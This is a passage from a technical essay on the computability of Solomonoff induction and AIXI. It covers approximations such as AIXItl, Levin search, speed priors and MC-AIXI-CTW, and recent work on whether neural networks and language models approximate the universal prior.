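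### Acting before the guesses settle

Leike and Hutter compare limit-computable functions to anytime algorithms, which give a preliminary answer whenever the user interrupts them. Someone who has to place a bet this afternoon must interrupt the program and use its latest guess. That guess is close to the right answer if the program has run long enough, but the user never learns whether it has.

The forecast can change greatly even after a long wait. Suppose the data are 50 bits with no visible pattern, and the programs found so far that print them have a total weight of about $2^{-50}$. A 20-bit program that is still running might eventually print the same 50 bits, followed by a 0. Its weight would be about a billion times the others' combined weight, so the forecast would jump to near certainty that the next bit is 0. If the data came from coin flips, the chance that such a program exists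 is under one in a billion, but no fixed waiting time can rule it out. No formula can give a safe waiting time for every case, because a program could then use the formula to compute the predictions.

Sterkenburg sees a dilemma in using the approximations. If the user decides when to stop by a computable rule, the rule and the approximation together form a computable predictor, which must fail on some computable sequence. If the rule is uncomputable, a computer cannot make the predictions.

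The choice of universal machine is arbitrary, and the usual defence is that predictors based on different machines almost surely come to agree as data accumulate. Neth points out that approximation also undermines this defence, because different computable approximations may not come to agree. Suppose one predictor uses Laplace's rule and another gives half its prior weight to the infinite sequence 010101... As the predictors observe this sequence, the second becomes almost certain that the pattern will continue forever, while the first always gives that a probability of zero.

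If all approximations had to agree about which sequences have zero probability, they would all rule out the same computable sequence, because each approximation must rule out at least one. Neth concludes that supporters of the theory must either give up guaranteed agreement or accept that the theory cannot guide real reasoners. The second option seems too strong, since two approximations may agree on everything their users ever observe. The users still lose the guarantee of agreement, which was a large part of the case for using a universal prior.

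### The level of AIXI

*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses a similar construction to prove that the agent AIXI is uncomputable on every universal machine. If a program could compute AIXI's actions, some computable world would give a reward of 0 as long as the agent acts as AIXI would, and a reward of 1 forever after it first acts differently. AIXI's estimates of its own reward become accurate, so its expected reward in this world would approach 0. But, as in the proof that AIXI stops exploring, the world keeps at least its prior weight $w$, so acting differently always has an expected reward of at least $w$. Once AIXI expects less than $w$ from its own plan, it would have to choose an action that AIXI does not choose, which is a contradiction.

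The arithmetical hierarchy ranks problems by how far they are beyond ordinary computers, based on the extra help a program would need to solve them. Computable problems are at level $\Delta_1$ and need none. At level $\Delta_2$, the program may consult a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that determines whether any given ordinary program halts. The problems at this level are exactly the limit-computable ones. At $\Delta_3$, the oracle also determines whether programs that use the first oracle halt, and so on for higher levels.

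Leike and Hutter prove that the following levels are sufficient:

| Agent | Exactly optimal actions | Near-optimal actions |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its computable environment, which never ends | $\Delta_2$ | $\Delta_1$ |
| AIXI with a finite lifetime | $\Delta_3$ | $\Delta_2$ |
| AIXI with an infinite horizon, original definition | $\Delta_4$ | $\Delta_3$ |
| AIXI with an infinite horizon, revised definition | $\Delta_3$ | $\Delta_2$ |

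For any one lifetime, say 100 cycles, AIXI's policy is a finite table, so some program contains it. The difficulty is finding that program, so the result for finite lifetimes is that no single method produces the right policy for every lifetime.

Near-optimal actions are easier to compute than optimal ones because ties make the exact optimum hard to identify. If two actions have different values, good enough approximations will show which is better. If the values are exactly equal, either action will do, but the order of the approximations may keep switching, so the agent may never learn that the actions are tied. An agent that accepts any action within, say, 0.01 of the best can ignore such small differences. The tolerance can shrink towards zero over time at any computable rate, so the agent loses very little value.

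The two definitions for an infinite horizon differ because some hypotheses stop producing percepts. Hutter's original definition counts rewards only in histories that continue forever. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the world ends, while another gives 0.01 and the world continues forever without further reward. Under the original definition, the agent chooses the second action. Leike and Hutter revised the definition to count each reward when it arrives, so the agent chooses the first. The agent also no longer has to determine which histories continue forever, which places the problem one level lower in the arithmetical hierarchy.

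An agent that knows its computable environment can compute near-optimal actions by looking far enough ahead that later rewards hardly matter. AIXI's remaining uncomputability comes from the universal prior rather than from planning. Under the revised definition, near-optimal AIXI has the same level of uncomputability as Solomonoff's predictions.

Some of these levels may be higher than necessary. Leike and Hutter construct universal machines on which even near-optimal AIXI would solve the halting problem, so it cannot be at $\Delta_1$ on those machines. On another special machine, the original infinite-horizon version is not limit-computable. But Leike's thesis shows only that exact AIXI under the revised definition is at least as hard as the halting problem on some machine, which leaves open whether it needs $\Delta_3$.

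### General predictors must be complex

Solomonoff's predictor has a short definition, but no program can run it. Legg proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that no short program is nearly as general.

Legg considers programs that guess the next bit of a sequence. In his definition, a program learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes on it. He allows the programs unlimited computing time and data. A simple program can learn some very complex sequences. For example, a program that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that is all 0s after some point, however complicated its beginning.

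A computable predictor that learns every sequence up to a given complexity must itself be at least about that complex. For any such predictor $p$, the sequence that always does the opposite of $p$'s guess has a program consisting of $p$ and a short instruction to reverse its output. So $p$ fails on a sequence whose complexity is at most $K(p)$ plus a constant. If $p$ learns all sequences of complexity up to $n$, the one it fails on must be more complex than $n$, so $K(p)$ must be at least about $n$. Guessing at random does not avoid the problem, because a program can calculate the probabilities of the guesses and choose the less likely bit.

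Legg also shows that a predictor of about this size is enough. It stores the number $h$ of programs of up to $n$ bits that print forever. To predict bit $k+1$, it runs all programs of up to $n$ bits in parallel until $h$ of them have printed $k+1$ bits, then predicts the next bit of one whose output matches the data so far. Early on, some of these $h$ programs may later stop, but for large enough $k$ only the $h$ programs that print forever get that far. Storing $h$ takes about $n + 2\log_2 n$ bits. For $n = 1{,}000$, the simplest predictor therefore has a complexity between about 1,000 and 1,020 bits, apart from constants.

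The number $h$ contains information about which programs run forever, and no general procedure can calculate it. Legg proves that predicting some individual sequences requires built-in information of this kind, which a predictor cannot learn by observing the sequence for longer. The result also holds for measures of complexity that include running time, because flipping a bit takes almost no time.

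This limits simple programs only if they have to learn every sequence up to a given complexity. A short program may still do well on the sequences that people care about.

Legg further shows that mathematicians cannot verify the most general predictors. Suppose they could prove from a fixed set of axioms, for arbitrarily large $n$, that some particular program learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$. A short program could then search through all proofs for one of this kind and run the predictor it found. It would need only the axioms, the search instructions and the number $n$, which takes few bits even when $n$ is a million. This short program would therefore be a simple predictor that learns all sequences up to a huge complexity, which the theorem rules out. Beyond some level of complexity, predictors this general exist, but mathematicians cannot prove from those axioms that any particular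 program is one.

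## What can be computed instead, and at what cost?

Hutter's computable version of AIXI, AIXItl, considers only programs of at most $l$ bits and runs each for at most $t$ steps per cycle. He first tried putting these limits on the hypotheses, so that the agent would mix all the short, fast environment programs and plan by expectimax. This agent would provably do well only compared with other agents that plan by brute force. That guarantee is weak, because a brute-force chess player with a reasonable amount of time plays very badly.

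AIXItl therefore searches over agents instead of worlds. Each program is a complete policy and may use any method, such as a chess engine or rules of thumb. After each history, it outputs an action and a claimed value, its estimate of the reward it would collect from then on, averaged under the universal prior. AIXItl takes the action of the program with the highest claimed value. To stop programs from winning with inflated values, Hutter admits only those with a mathematical proof that their claimed value never exceeds the true value.

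Such programs exist because the true value, though uncomputable, can be approximated from below. A program can run the approximation for a fixed number of steps and output the value it has reached. Given enough time, programs of this kind can come arbitrarily close to the best possible value.

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Write out every string of $l_P$ bits and check whether it encodes a proof that some program never overrates itself. Keep the programs with proofs.
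2. Discard programs longer than $l$ bits.
3. Run each remaining program on the history for at most $t$ steps. If it has not finished, set its claim to 0.
4. Take the action of the program with the highest claim, receive the next percept and return to step 3.

There are about $2^l$ programs to run, so each cycle takes time of order $t \cdot 2^l$. For $l = 100$, this is about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ times $t$. If $t$ were a million steps, a computer performing $10^{18}$ steps per second would need about 40 billion years to choose one action. A limit of 100 bits would also exclude the 160-bit Python program that prints alternating digits.

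The proof search takes even more computation. Checking all the candidate proofs takes about $l_P^2 \cdot 2^{l_P}$ steps, and a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program. With 1,000-bit proofs, the search would take about $10^{307}$ steps. The agent has to run the search only once, but Hutter concedes that it would take far longer than any realistic number of cycles.

### What AIXItl is optimal at

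Hutter proves that, after every history, AIXItl's claim is at least as high as that of any program within the limits that has a short enough proof that it never overstates its expected reward. This follows almost directly from the construction. Because the claims are proven lower bounds, a high claim guarantees a high expected reward under the universal prior. But a program that acts very well may still not be selected if it cannot compute a high enough bound within $t$ steps, or if the proof that it never overstates its expected reward is too long or does not exist. AIXItl also depends on the choice of universal machine, as AIXI does, because the universal prior determines the true values.

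AIXItl may also switch programs in every cycle, so each program has to continue what another started. Hutter compares this to taking over someone else's chess game halfway through. Changing players between games does no harm, but in a world without such breaks, a specialised program may never have a good moment to take over.

Encryption shows how much the time limit matters. Someone who knows the public key can in principle decrypt a message by factoring the key, and a short program can do this. AIXI would need very little experience to learn that program, because its definition ignores running time. AIXItl would first have to find the factors, which would take impractically long.

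Hutter expects that removing the factor $2^l$ without giving up universality will be very difficult. A related algorithm of his avoids this factor by searching for provably correct programs and running the fastest one, but it requires an even larger one-off computation.

### Levin search

AIXItl gives every program the same amount of time. Leonid Levin's 1973 search method gives shorter programs more time and needs no preset limits on length or time. It applies to problems where we can check a proposed solution, such as finding a program that prints a given string.

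In phase $i$, the search runs every program of length $\ell \le i$ for $2^{i-\ell}$ steps. Each new phase doubles the time for every program and adds programs one bit longer. A 10-bit program that needs 1,024 steps succeeds in phase 20, as does a 15-bit program that needs 32 steps.

Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) calculate in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* that the first $k$ phases take $2^{k+1}(k-1)+2$ steps, or about 40 million for 20 phases. Someone who already knew the 10-bit program would need only 1,024 steps. The largest factor in this overhead is $2^\ell$, which depends on the program's length $\ell$ in bits and does not grow with its running time. The search is therefore feasible when a very short program solves the problem, but for a 100-bit program the factor is again about $10^{30}$.

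Levin search finds the program that minimises length plus the logarithm of running time, up to rounding. The minimum is a time-sensitive version of Kolmogorov complexity:

$$Kt(x) = \min_p\{\,\text{length}(p) + \log_2 \text{time}(p,x)\,\}.$$

Unlike $K$, this quantity is computable. Suppose a 20-bit program has printed $x$ after 1,024 steps, giving a value of $20 + \log_2 1{,}024 = 30$. A 10-bit program that is still running after $2^{20}$ steps can no longer achieve a lower value, so we can abandon it without knowing whether it would ever halt.

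### Priors that penalise slow programs

Jürgen Schmidhuber used the same idea in 2002 to define the speed prior. Filan and colleagues show that, up to a constant factor, it gives each program of length $\ell$ that prints $x$ in $t$ steps a weight of $2^{-2\ell}/t$. They also propose a second speed prior, $S_{Kt}$, with weights of $2^{-\ell}/t$, so doubling a program's running time halves its weight, as does adding one bit to its length.

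Suppose a 10-bit program and an 18-bit program both print the data, the first in about a million steps and the second in about a thousand. Solomonoff's prior favours the shorter program by a factor of 256. $S_{Kt}$ favours the faster program by a factor of 4. Schmidhuber's prior favours the shorter program by a factor of 64, because each bit of length counts twice in it.

A computer can calculate speed priors to any accuracy because it can bound the weight it has not yet counted. After $k$ phases of Levin's procedure, the remaining contributions to Schmidhuber's prior add up to at most $2^{-k}$, whereas no such bound is computable for Solomonoff's prior.

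The guarantee for $S_{Kt}$ is much weaker. Filan and colleagues bound its missing weight after $k$ phases by $2/(k+1)$. To be sure that less than a millionth is missing, we would need 20 phases for Schmidhuber's prior but about two million for $S_{Kt}$, and the running time roughly doubles with each phase.

Speed priors predict well when the data come from a process that runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the data. For a deterministic sequence, the argument is the same as for dominance. If a program of length $\ell$ prints the first $n$ bits in $t(n)$ steps, then $S_{Kt}$ gives them a probability of at least $2^{-\ell}/t(n)$, and its total log loss is at most

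$$\ell + \log_2 t(n).$$

For a 1,000-bit program that takes $n^2$ steps, the bound is about 1,040 bits after a million predictions and 1,060 after a billion. Solomonoff's predictor would have a fixed bound of about 1,000, so the difference is small, at least for worlds that are quick to compute.

| | Schmidhuber's prior | $S_{Kt}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on a deterministic polynomial-time sequence | At most of order $\log n$ | At most of order $\log n$ |
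| Extra loss on random polynomial-time data | No useful bound known | At most of order $\sqrt{n\log n}$ |
| Time to compute in the worst case | Exponential | Doubly exponential |
| Time to compute on a polynomial-time sequence | Polynomial | Exponential |

The difference on random data comes from counting bits twice. A program that reproduces $n$ coin flips needs about $n$ bits to contain them. $S_{Kt}$ gives the flips a probability of about $2^{-n}$, as it should, apart from a factor that depends on running time. The corresponding lower bound for Schmidhuber's prior is only about $2^{-2n}$, so the proof allows a loss that grows in proportion to $n$. Filan and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that Schmidhuber's prior has no comparable guarantee on random data.

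No program can compute either prior in polynomial time in general. Putnam's argument applies here too. A sequence built to make such a program's predictions fail would also take only polynomial time to compute, so the prior would have to learn to predict it, which is a contradiction.

Fixing limits on a process's description length and running time beforehand allows a faster predictor. In 1989, Vladimir Vovk constructed one that runs in polynomial time and learns every process within the chosen limits. It may fail on processes that exceed them, whereas $S_{Kt}$ covers all polynomial-time processes at once.

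Penalizing running time also amounts to assuming that the world takes little computation to simulate. Hutter mentions the chemistry of biological molecules as a possible exception.

### An approximation that ran

None of these methods produced a practical general agent. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) built one in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* by making much larger simplifications. Their agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, replaces the universal prior with a mixture over simple statistical models and the full expectimax calculation with random sampling.

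The models, called prediction suffix trees, use the most recent bits of the history to assign a probability to the next bit. A tree may use only the last bit in some cases and go further back in others. In one example, if the last two bits are 1 and then 0, the tree gives a probability of 0.3 that the next bit is a 1, whatever came before.

The agent learns these probabilities by counting. If $a$ zeros and $b$ ones have followed a context, the estimated probability of a 1 is

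$$\frac{b+\tfrac12}{a+b+1}.$$

After one 0 and three 1s, for example, this is 0.7.

The prior weight of a tree is $2^{-\Gamma}$, where $\Gamma$ is the number of bits needed to describe its shape. The code uses a 1 for each branching point and a 0 for each endpoint, but endpoints at the maximum depth need no symbol. The tree in the example has two branching points and three endpoints, so with a maximum depth of 3 its code is 10100 and its weight is 1/32. $\Gamma$ takes the place of Kolmogorov complexity and can be computed directly from the tree.

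There are 26 trees of depth up to 3 and 458,330 of depth up to 5, so updating them one at a time soon becomes impossible. Context-tree weighting, which Frans Willems and two colleagues published in 1995, computes the whole mixture without listing the trees. Let $P(c)$ be the probability that the mixture gives to all the bits that have followed the context $c$. Below the maximum depth,

$$P(c) = \tfrac12\,P_{\text{count}}(c) + \tfrac12\,P(0c)\,P(1c).$$

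The first term applies the counting rule with $c$ as an endpoint, and the second extends the context one bit further into the past. A new bit changes only the values along one path through the tree, so an update at depth 96 involves about 100 contexts, even though the mixture contains more than $2^{2^{95}}$ trees.

To use this method in an agent, Veness and colleagues include the actions in the context, but the trees predict only the bits of the percepts.

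### Planning by sampling

A full expectimax search must consider every action and every possible percept. The agent's version of noughts and crosses has 9 actions and 19,683 possible observations, so looking ahead just one cycle involves 177,147 combinations. Veness and colleagues instead use Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures from the learned model and focuses mostly on the promising ones.

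Each simulated future starts at the current history and moves down a tree of the futures sampled so far. At each decision, the search picks the action with the highest estimated value plus a bonus of

$$C\sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}},$$

where $T(h)$ counts visits to the history $h$, $T(ha)$ counts how often the search has tried the action $a$ there, and $C$ sets the amount of exploration. With $C = 1$ and 100 visits, an action tried 4 times gets a bonus of about 1.07 and one tried 60 times gets about 0.28. When the search reaches a new situation, it adds it to the tree, chooses random actions up to the horizon, and updates the average reward of every situation along the path.

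During each simulation, the agent updates its context trees as if the sampled percepts were real, then restores them afterwards. The plan therefore accounts for what the agent would learn as it acts. As the number of simulations grows, the estimates converge to the expectimax values for the agent's model.

The agent had only enough computing power to look 2 to 12 cycles ahead, so it often undervalued information that would help it later. Veness and colleagues added random actions to make up for this. In one test, the chance of a random action began at 99 percent and fell to about 36 percent after 10,000 cycles.

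### The results from 2010

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on small mazes and games without telling it the rules. In Tiger, one of two doors hides gold, with a reward of 10, and the other hides a tiger, with a penalty of 100. Listening carries a penalty of 1 and identifies the tiger's door correctly 85 percent of the time. In Extended Tiger, the reward for the gold is 30, but the agent can hear the tiger only while seated and must stand up before opening a door.

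The table shows how much experience and search time the agent needed for near-optimal play, and its average reward per cycle over 5,000 cycles without random actions. The rows use different reward scales, so their scores are not comparable.

| Domain | Cycles of experience | Search time per cycle | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-cell maze | 5,000 | 0.1 s | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 0.5 s | 1.28 |
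| Tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 s | 1.12 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 0.3 s | 0.24 |
| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 4.1 s | 0.60 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 2.5 s | 0.25 |
| Three-card poker | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s | 0.06 |

In the poker game, the best possible average is 1/18, or about 0.056, which the agent matched to within rounding. In noughts and crosses, it played against an opponent that moved at random, and it had half a million cycles of practice, which is a lot for such a small game. Winning every game in three moves would have earned 0.67 per cycle.

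The agent matched or beat two other learning algorithms, U-Tree and Active-LZ, wherever Veness and colleagues could run the comparison. The researchers also replaced the tree search with a simpler planner that only averages random futures after each possible first action. The score in Extended Tiger fell from 3.97 to −0.97, about what an agent would get by listening forever. In the other seven domains, the simpler planner did as well or nearly as well. The researchers concluded that most of their tests depended more on learning a good model than on planning several steps ahead.

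The hardest test was a version of Pac-Man with about $10^{60}$ possible states, in which the agent could not see the whole maze. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but it did not learn to chase them after eating a power pill. It was still improving with more experience and more search.

These results showed that AIXI could guide the design of a working program, which had been in doubt. They are now of historical interest and provide little evidence of what agents can do today. Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect their agent to cope with real images or sound.

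The restriction to suffix trees also removes most of what made the prior universal. For example, a very short program can print a sequence with a 1 in every thousandth place and 0s everywhere else, so Solomonoff's predictor would lose only a small, fixed number of bits on it. A tree of depth 96 uses only the last 96 symbols, so it makes the same prediction after 96 zeros as after 999. At best, it assigns a probability of 1/904 to a 1 after such a run, so it keeps losing about 11 bits per thousand symbols for as long as the sequence continues.

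The planner has a guarantee for a narrower class of worlds, in which the rules do not change, the next percept depends only on a fixed number of recent cycles, and some policy keeps every possible situation recurring. Veness and colleagues prove that an ideal Bayesian agent with a mixture over a countable set of such worlds achieves nearly the best long-run average reward if its lifetime is long enough, but they admit that the argument is not fully rigorous for the program they ran.

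### Later approximations

Work on this design has continued. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, describes the usual approach as combining some kind of Bayesian mixture with Monte Carlo tree search or another reinforcement learning algorithm. MC-AIXI-CTW is still a standard reference. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) cites the 2011 journal paper on the agent when it calls practical approximations of AIXI a key area of interest.

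A newer proposal, Self-AIXI, replaces the search through all future sequences of actions with predictions of the agent's own behavior. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) explains that the agent keeps a mixture over policies and updates each policy's weight according to how well it predicts the agent's actions. The agent uses this mixture to predict its later behavior, estimates the value of each available action from that prediction, and takes the action with the highest estimate.

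Under suitable assumptions, Self-AIXI converges to the same value as AIXI if it explores enough to learn an accurate model of the world. The exploration condition matters. The same paper states that AIXI eventually acts optimally in any environment to which it gives a positive prior probability, but Orseau's two-lever example contradicts this. Self-AIXI also needs a model of the environment. If that model is the universal mixture, the agent is no more computable than AIXI, so a working version has to restrict the mixture. The model-free agent AIQI is not a practical replacement either, because its proof relies on hypothetical oracles. The other main approach is to train a neural network as the predictor.

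### Neth's dilemma

Putnam's argument shows that every computable version must exclude some computable worlds. AIXItl leaves out policies that are too long, too slow or too hard to verify. Speed priors may fail in worlds that are slow to compute, and suffix trees miss patterns that depend on observations too far in the past.

In Neth's dilemma, supporters of Solomonoff's theory can defend an arbitrary choice of machine by appealing to long-run agreement, or defend an uncomputable prior by appealing to approximations. They cannot do both, because approximations based on different machines may never come to agree.

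Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart proved in 2018 that if one prior gives positive probability to something another rules out, the first must also give positive probability to the two polarising. Priors polarise when, as they receive the same evidence, they come to disagree completely about some event, with one giving it a probability near 1 and the other near 0.

Two people who agree on the universal machine could still disagree in their predictions because they approximate the prior in different ways. On the sequence that has a 1 in every thousandth place, a context-tree predictor of depth 1,000 would eventually assign each 1 a probability close to 100 percent, while the predictor of depth 96 would keep assigning it about 0.1 percent, however much data they shared.

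Approximations that all rule out the same sequences would converge, but this requires assuming in advance that the world does not contain certain computable patterns. For example, two speed priors, Schmidhuber's and $S_{Kt}$, both make errors more and more rarely on deterministic sequences computable in polynomial time, so they agree on nearly every prediction. If we assume that the world is like this, we can have both a computable predictor and long-run agreement. Neth says that his argument raises no new problem for people who already accept that a prior expresses assumptions about the world.

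One reply is that an agent's real probabilities could be the uncomputable ones, with the approximations only as tools for estimating them. Neth grants that this would escape the dilemma, but doubts that a physical agent can have an uncomputable prior. If everything the agent represents and does follows from a computable rule, it is hard to see what would make the uncomputable prior its own. The reply is more plausible for a person who uses the theory as a standard and knowingly falls short of it.

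### The ideal as a gold standard

In a 1997 passage that Neth quotes, Solomonoff defended algorithmic probability, writing that it could be "a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems" even though it is uncomputable. Veness and colleagues compare AIXI to the minimax rule, which defines the best play in a game whether or not anyone can calculate it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes AIXI as a theoretical gold standard for a single learning agent, but notes that AIXI can fail to become optimal over time.

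Hutter argues that a precise definition is progress even when nobody can compute what it defines, because it turns the problem of intelligence into a question about computation. One can then derive simpler methods from the definition. For example, the minimum description length principle is a scaled-down form of universal induction that selects the statistical model with the shortest combined description of model and data.

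He also raises a serious objection to his own programme. Evolution may have used an enormous amount of computation to find information stored in our genes that guides human reasoning. If an efficient intelligence needs such information, nobody could derive it from a short definition in any reasonable time. Legg's proof that very general predictors must be complex makes this worry more credible, although it does not show that human-level intelligence requires so much generality.

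Solomonoff induction is a useful ideal for prediction. It led to methods such as context-tree weighting with a simplicity prior, and its dominance property describes precisely what a predictor loses when it leaves hypotheses out. But nobody can measure how far a given predictor is from the ideal on real data, since that would require computing the ideal's predictions.

The defence is weaker for action because a closer approximation to AIXI is not always a better agent. MC-AIXI-CTW explored at random because it lacked the computing power to plan far enough ahead, but Orseau's result implies that even an agent with unlimited computing power has a reason to explore more than AIXI does.

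## Do today's neural networks approximate it?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Training adjusts its parameters, often billions of numbers, to lower its log loss. The universal mixture also has low log loss, because of dominance. Several researchers have therefore proposed that such networks approximate Solomonoff induction. Even if they do, they may not resemble an agent that maximises expected utility, because a good predictor need not have goals.

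### Training on random programs

No program can compute the universal prior $M$, but it is possible in principle to sample from it by running a universal machine on coin flips. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) trained networks on such samples. If every training sequence comes from a different random program, the predictor with the lowest average log loss is the Bayesian mixture over those programs. A network that reached this minimum would make the same predictions as the mixture without having Bayes' rule programmed into it.

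Grau-Moya and colleagues had to limit each sampled program to 1,000 steps and 256 output symbols. Their universal machine, BrainPhoque, has seven instructions, and only about 1 in 5,000 of its random programs printed anything without a regular pattern. Favouring some instructions over others raised the yield of interesting programs 137-fold. They proved that the prior remains universal after such a change, much as Sterkenburg had shown that other random sources can replace the fair coin.

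They trained five kinds of network in three sizes, each on 64 million sequences. The largest Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, had only six layers.

The test on data from random suffix trees was the most informative, because context-tree weighting gives the exact Bayesian optimum for such data. The largest Transformer matched that optimum on sequences of the training length, and the largest LSTM, an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time, came close. So training alone can produce the predictions of a Bayesian mixture, at least for a simple class of hypotheses.

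No such benchmark exists for the BrainPhoque data. The researchers instead calculated an upper bound on Solomonoff's log loss from the length of the program that generated each sequence, after removing instructions that did nothing. All the networks had a lower loss than this bound. But Solomonoff's predictor also counts every other program that prints the same sequence, so its true loss is lower than the bound by an unknown amount and could still be far below the networks' losses.

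Training on BrainPhoque data also helped the networks somewhat on other tasks. Transformers became slightly more accurate on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing strings and adding binary numbers, and LSTMs improved most on the suffix trees. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their networks are universal in Solomonoff's sense.

### What a small error can cost

Training never quite reaches the minimum loss. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculate what happens if a network's expected log loss, on data drawn from the mixture, is at most $\eta$ bits above the minimum in total. Averaged over worlds according to the prior, its total squared error exceeds the mixture's by at most $0.69\,\eta$. In a single world $\mu$, however, the extra error can be of order

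$$\eta\, 2^{K(\mu)},$$

and Li and Teng prove that no better general bound is possible.

Suppose $\eta$ is 0.01 and some deterministic world begins with a string to which the mixture gives a probability of $2^{-30}$. We build a predictor that copies the mixture, except that it gives 50-50 forecasts for the $N$ steps after this string in this world. Each changed forecast adds at most one bit of loss, and only when the data begin with that string. The expected added loss is therefore at most $N/2^{30}$ bits, so $N$ can be more than 10 million. Tests on random samples from the mixture would almost never reveal the change, but in that world the predictor guesses blindly 10 million times. If the world's own prior weight is close to $2^{-30}$, the exact mixture could make at most about 30 forecasts that bad there.

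This suggests one way a predictor could do very well on broad benchmarks but badly in rare situations. The theory's remedy is to train more on rare tasks that matter. If a family of tasks makes up a fraction $\lambda$ of the training data, the bound on the extra error on those tasks is proportional to $\log(1/\lambda) + \eta/\lambda$, however rare they were originally.

Changing the universal machine can also multiply the effect of the error. If description lengths on two machines differ by at most $c$ bits, the factor is up to $4^c$, which is 16,384 when $c = 7$.

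The paper is a preprint, and Li and Teng state that they used AI tools to develop and draft all the proofs, which they then checked and revised. The theorems assume that the training data come from the mixture the network is meant to learn. Human text does not come from a universal machine fed coin flips, so the theorems do not measure how close any existing language model is to Solomonoff induction.

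### Simplicity before training

A network may favour simple patterns even if its training data do not come from random programs. Mingard, Rees and colleagues looked for such a bias in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025). They studied networks that compute Boolean functions, which give a yes-or-no answer for each combination of yes-or-no inputs. Each random choice of a network's parameters produces a function, and repeating this many times shows how probable each function is before training. These probabilities are a prior over functions.

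The researchers could not compute Kolmogorov complexity, so they used $\tilde K$, a measure based on the Lempel-Ziv compression method. They found that the probability of a function $f$ roughly follows

$$P(f) \approx 2^{-\tilde K(f)}.$$

This bias is strong. A function of seven inputs is a table of 128 answers, so there are $2^{128}$ such functions, and filling in the table with coin flips would give each a probability of $2^{-128}$. Under the formula, random networks produce a function that compresses to 20 bits with a probability of about $2^{-20}$, which is about $2^{108}$ times as high. The result changed little when the researchers drew the parameters from different distributions or used other measures of complexity.

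This is direct evidence of a simplicity bias, but in small networks on a small set of functions. A network computing a function of seven inputs always gives an answer after one pass, whereas Solomonoff's prior covers programs that can run for any length of time.

### Language models as Solomonoff inductors

In *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, Wan and Mei (2025) argue more broadly that training a language model approximates the universal prior and that the model's next-token predictions approximate those of Solomonoff induction.

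Wan and Mei's construction uses arithmetic coding, which lets any predictor compress a text into about as many bits as its total log loss on that text. The language model, the compressed text, the number of decoding steps and a random seed together form a program that prints the text and then continues it. For each text $x$, they add up $2^{-\text{length}}$ over all seeds to get $\overline M(x)$.

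Wan and Mei's first theorem has two parts. The first, that $\overline M(x) \le M(x)$, is sound because $M$ already counts these programs. But the same construction works for an untrained network, so the inequality doesn't show any effect of training. The second part is that $\overline M$ approaches $M$ as the model's loss falls. A lower loss does shorten the compressed text and so raises $\overline M$, but they do not prove that the gap closes.

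The second theorem concerns predictions. Its proof shows that $\overline M$ predicts roughly as the language model does, which is expected because $\overline M$ is built from the model's own probabilities. The proof also assumes that $\overline M$ predicts roughly as $M$ does, but this doesn't follow from the inequality. Suppose $M(x)$ is 0.010 and $M(x1)$ is 0.002, so Solomonoff's predictor gives a 20 percent probability that the next bit is 1. If $\overline M(x)$ were 0.001 and $\overline M(x1)$ were 0.0009, both would be below the true values, but the predicted probability would be 90 percent.

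Putnam's argument also rules out agreement on every sequence, because any fixed language model is a computable predictor.

The choice of universal machine also matters. Wan and Mei build the trained parameters into the machine, so programs do not have to include them. On an ordinary machine, each program for a model with 7 billion 16-bit parameters would be up to 112 billion bits longer.

Wan and Mei also ran an experiment on few-shot learning, in which a prompt includes a few solved examples. Their theory led them to prefer examples whose correct label the model had given a low probability. They compared these with examples that were easy for the model, using four small Qwen and Llama models on three text classification tasks. The harder examples gave higher accuracy in all 12 comparisons, by 0.1 to 13.5 percentage points. The result may help people write prompts, but it is weak evidence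 for the theory, because almost any account of learning would lead one to expect mistakes to be more informative than successes.

### A link to learning theory

Troiani and Murfet (2026) prove a more precise result in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, connecting $M$ to singular learning theory. This theory is Sumio Watanabe's account of Bayesian learning in models, such as neural networks, where many parameter settings can give the same predictions.

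In this theory, the evidence $Z_n$ is the probability that a model gives to $n$ observations, averaged over a prior on its parameters. Watanabe showed how it shrinks as data accumulate. Troiani and Murfet prove that the universal prior does at least as well, up to a constant. For independent observations $X^n$ from a fixed source,

$$-\ln M(X^n) \le nL_n(w_0) + \lambda \ln n - (m-1)\ln\ln n + \text{a bounded term}.$$

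Here $nL_n(w_0)$ is the total log loss of the best parameters $w_0$, the learning coefficient $\lambda$ measures the model's effective complexity, and $m$ is a whole number that contributes a small correction. In ordinary statistical models, $\lambda$ is half the number of parameters, so learning 1,000 parameters from a million observations adds about 10,000 bits to the loss. If $\lambda$ were 50 instead of 500 and $m$ were 1, it would add about 1,000 bits.

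The hard part of the proof is that one fixed program has to work for any amount of data. The program draws the model's parameters at random, but only as precisely as it needs. Before printing observation $t$, it narrows down the parameters until the remaining imprecision can change the logarithm of that observation's probability by at most $1/t^2$. These errors add up to at most $\pi^2/6$ over all observations, so the program gives every sequence a probability within a factor of about 5.2 of $Z_n$. Dominance then extends the bound to $M$, loosened by the program's length.

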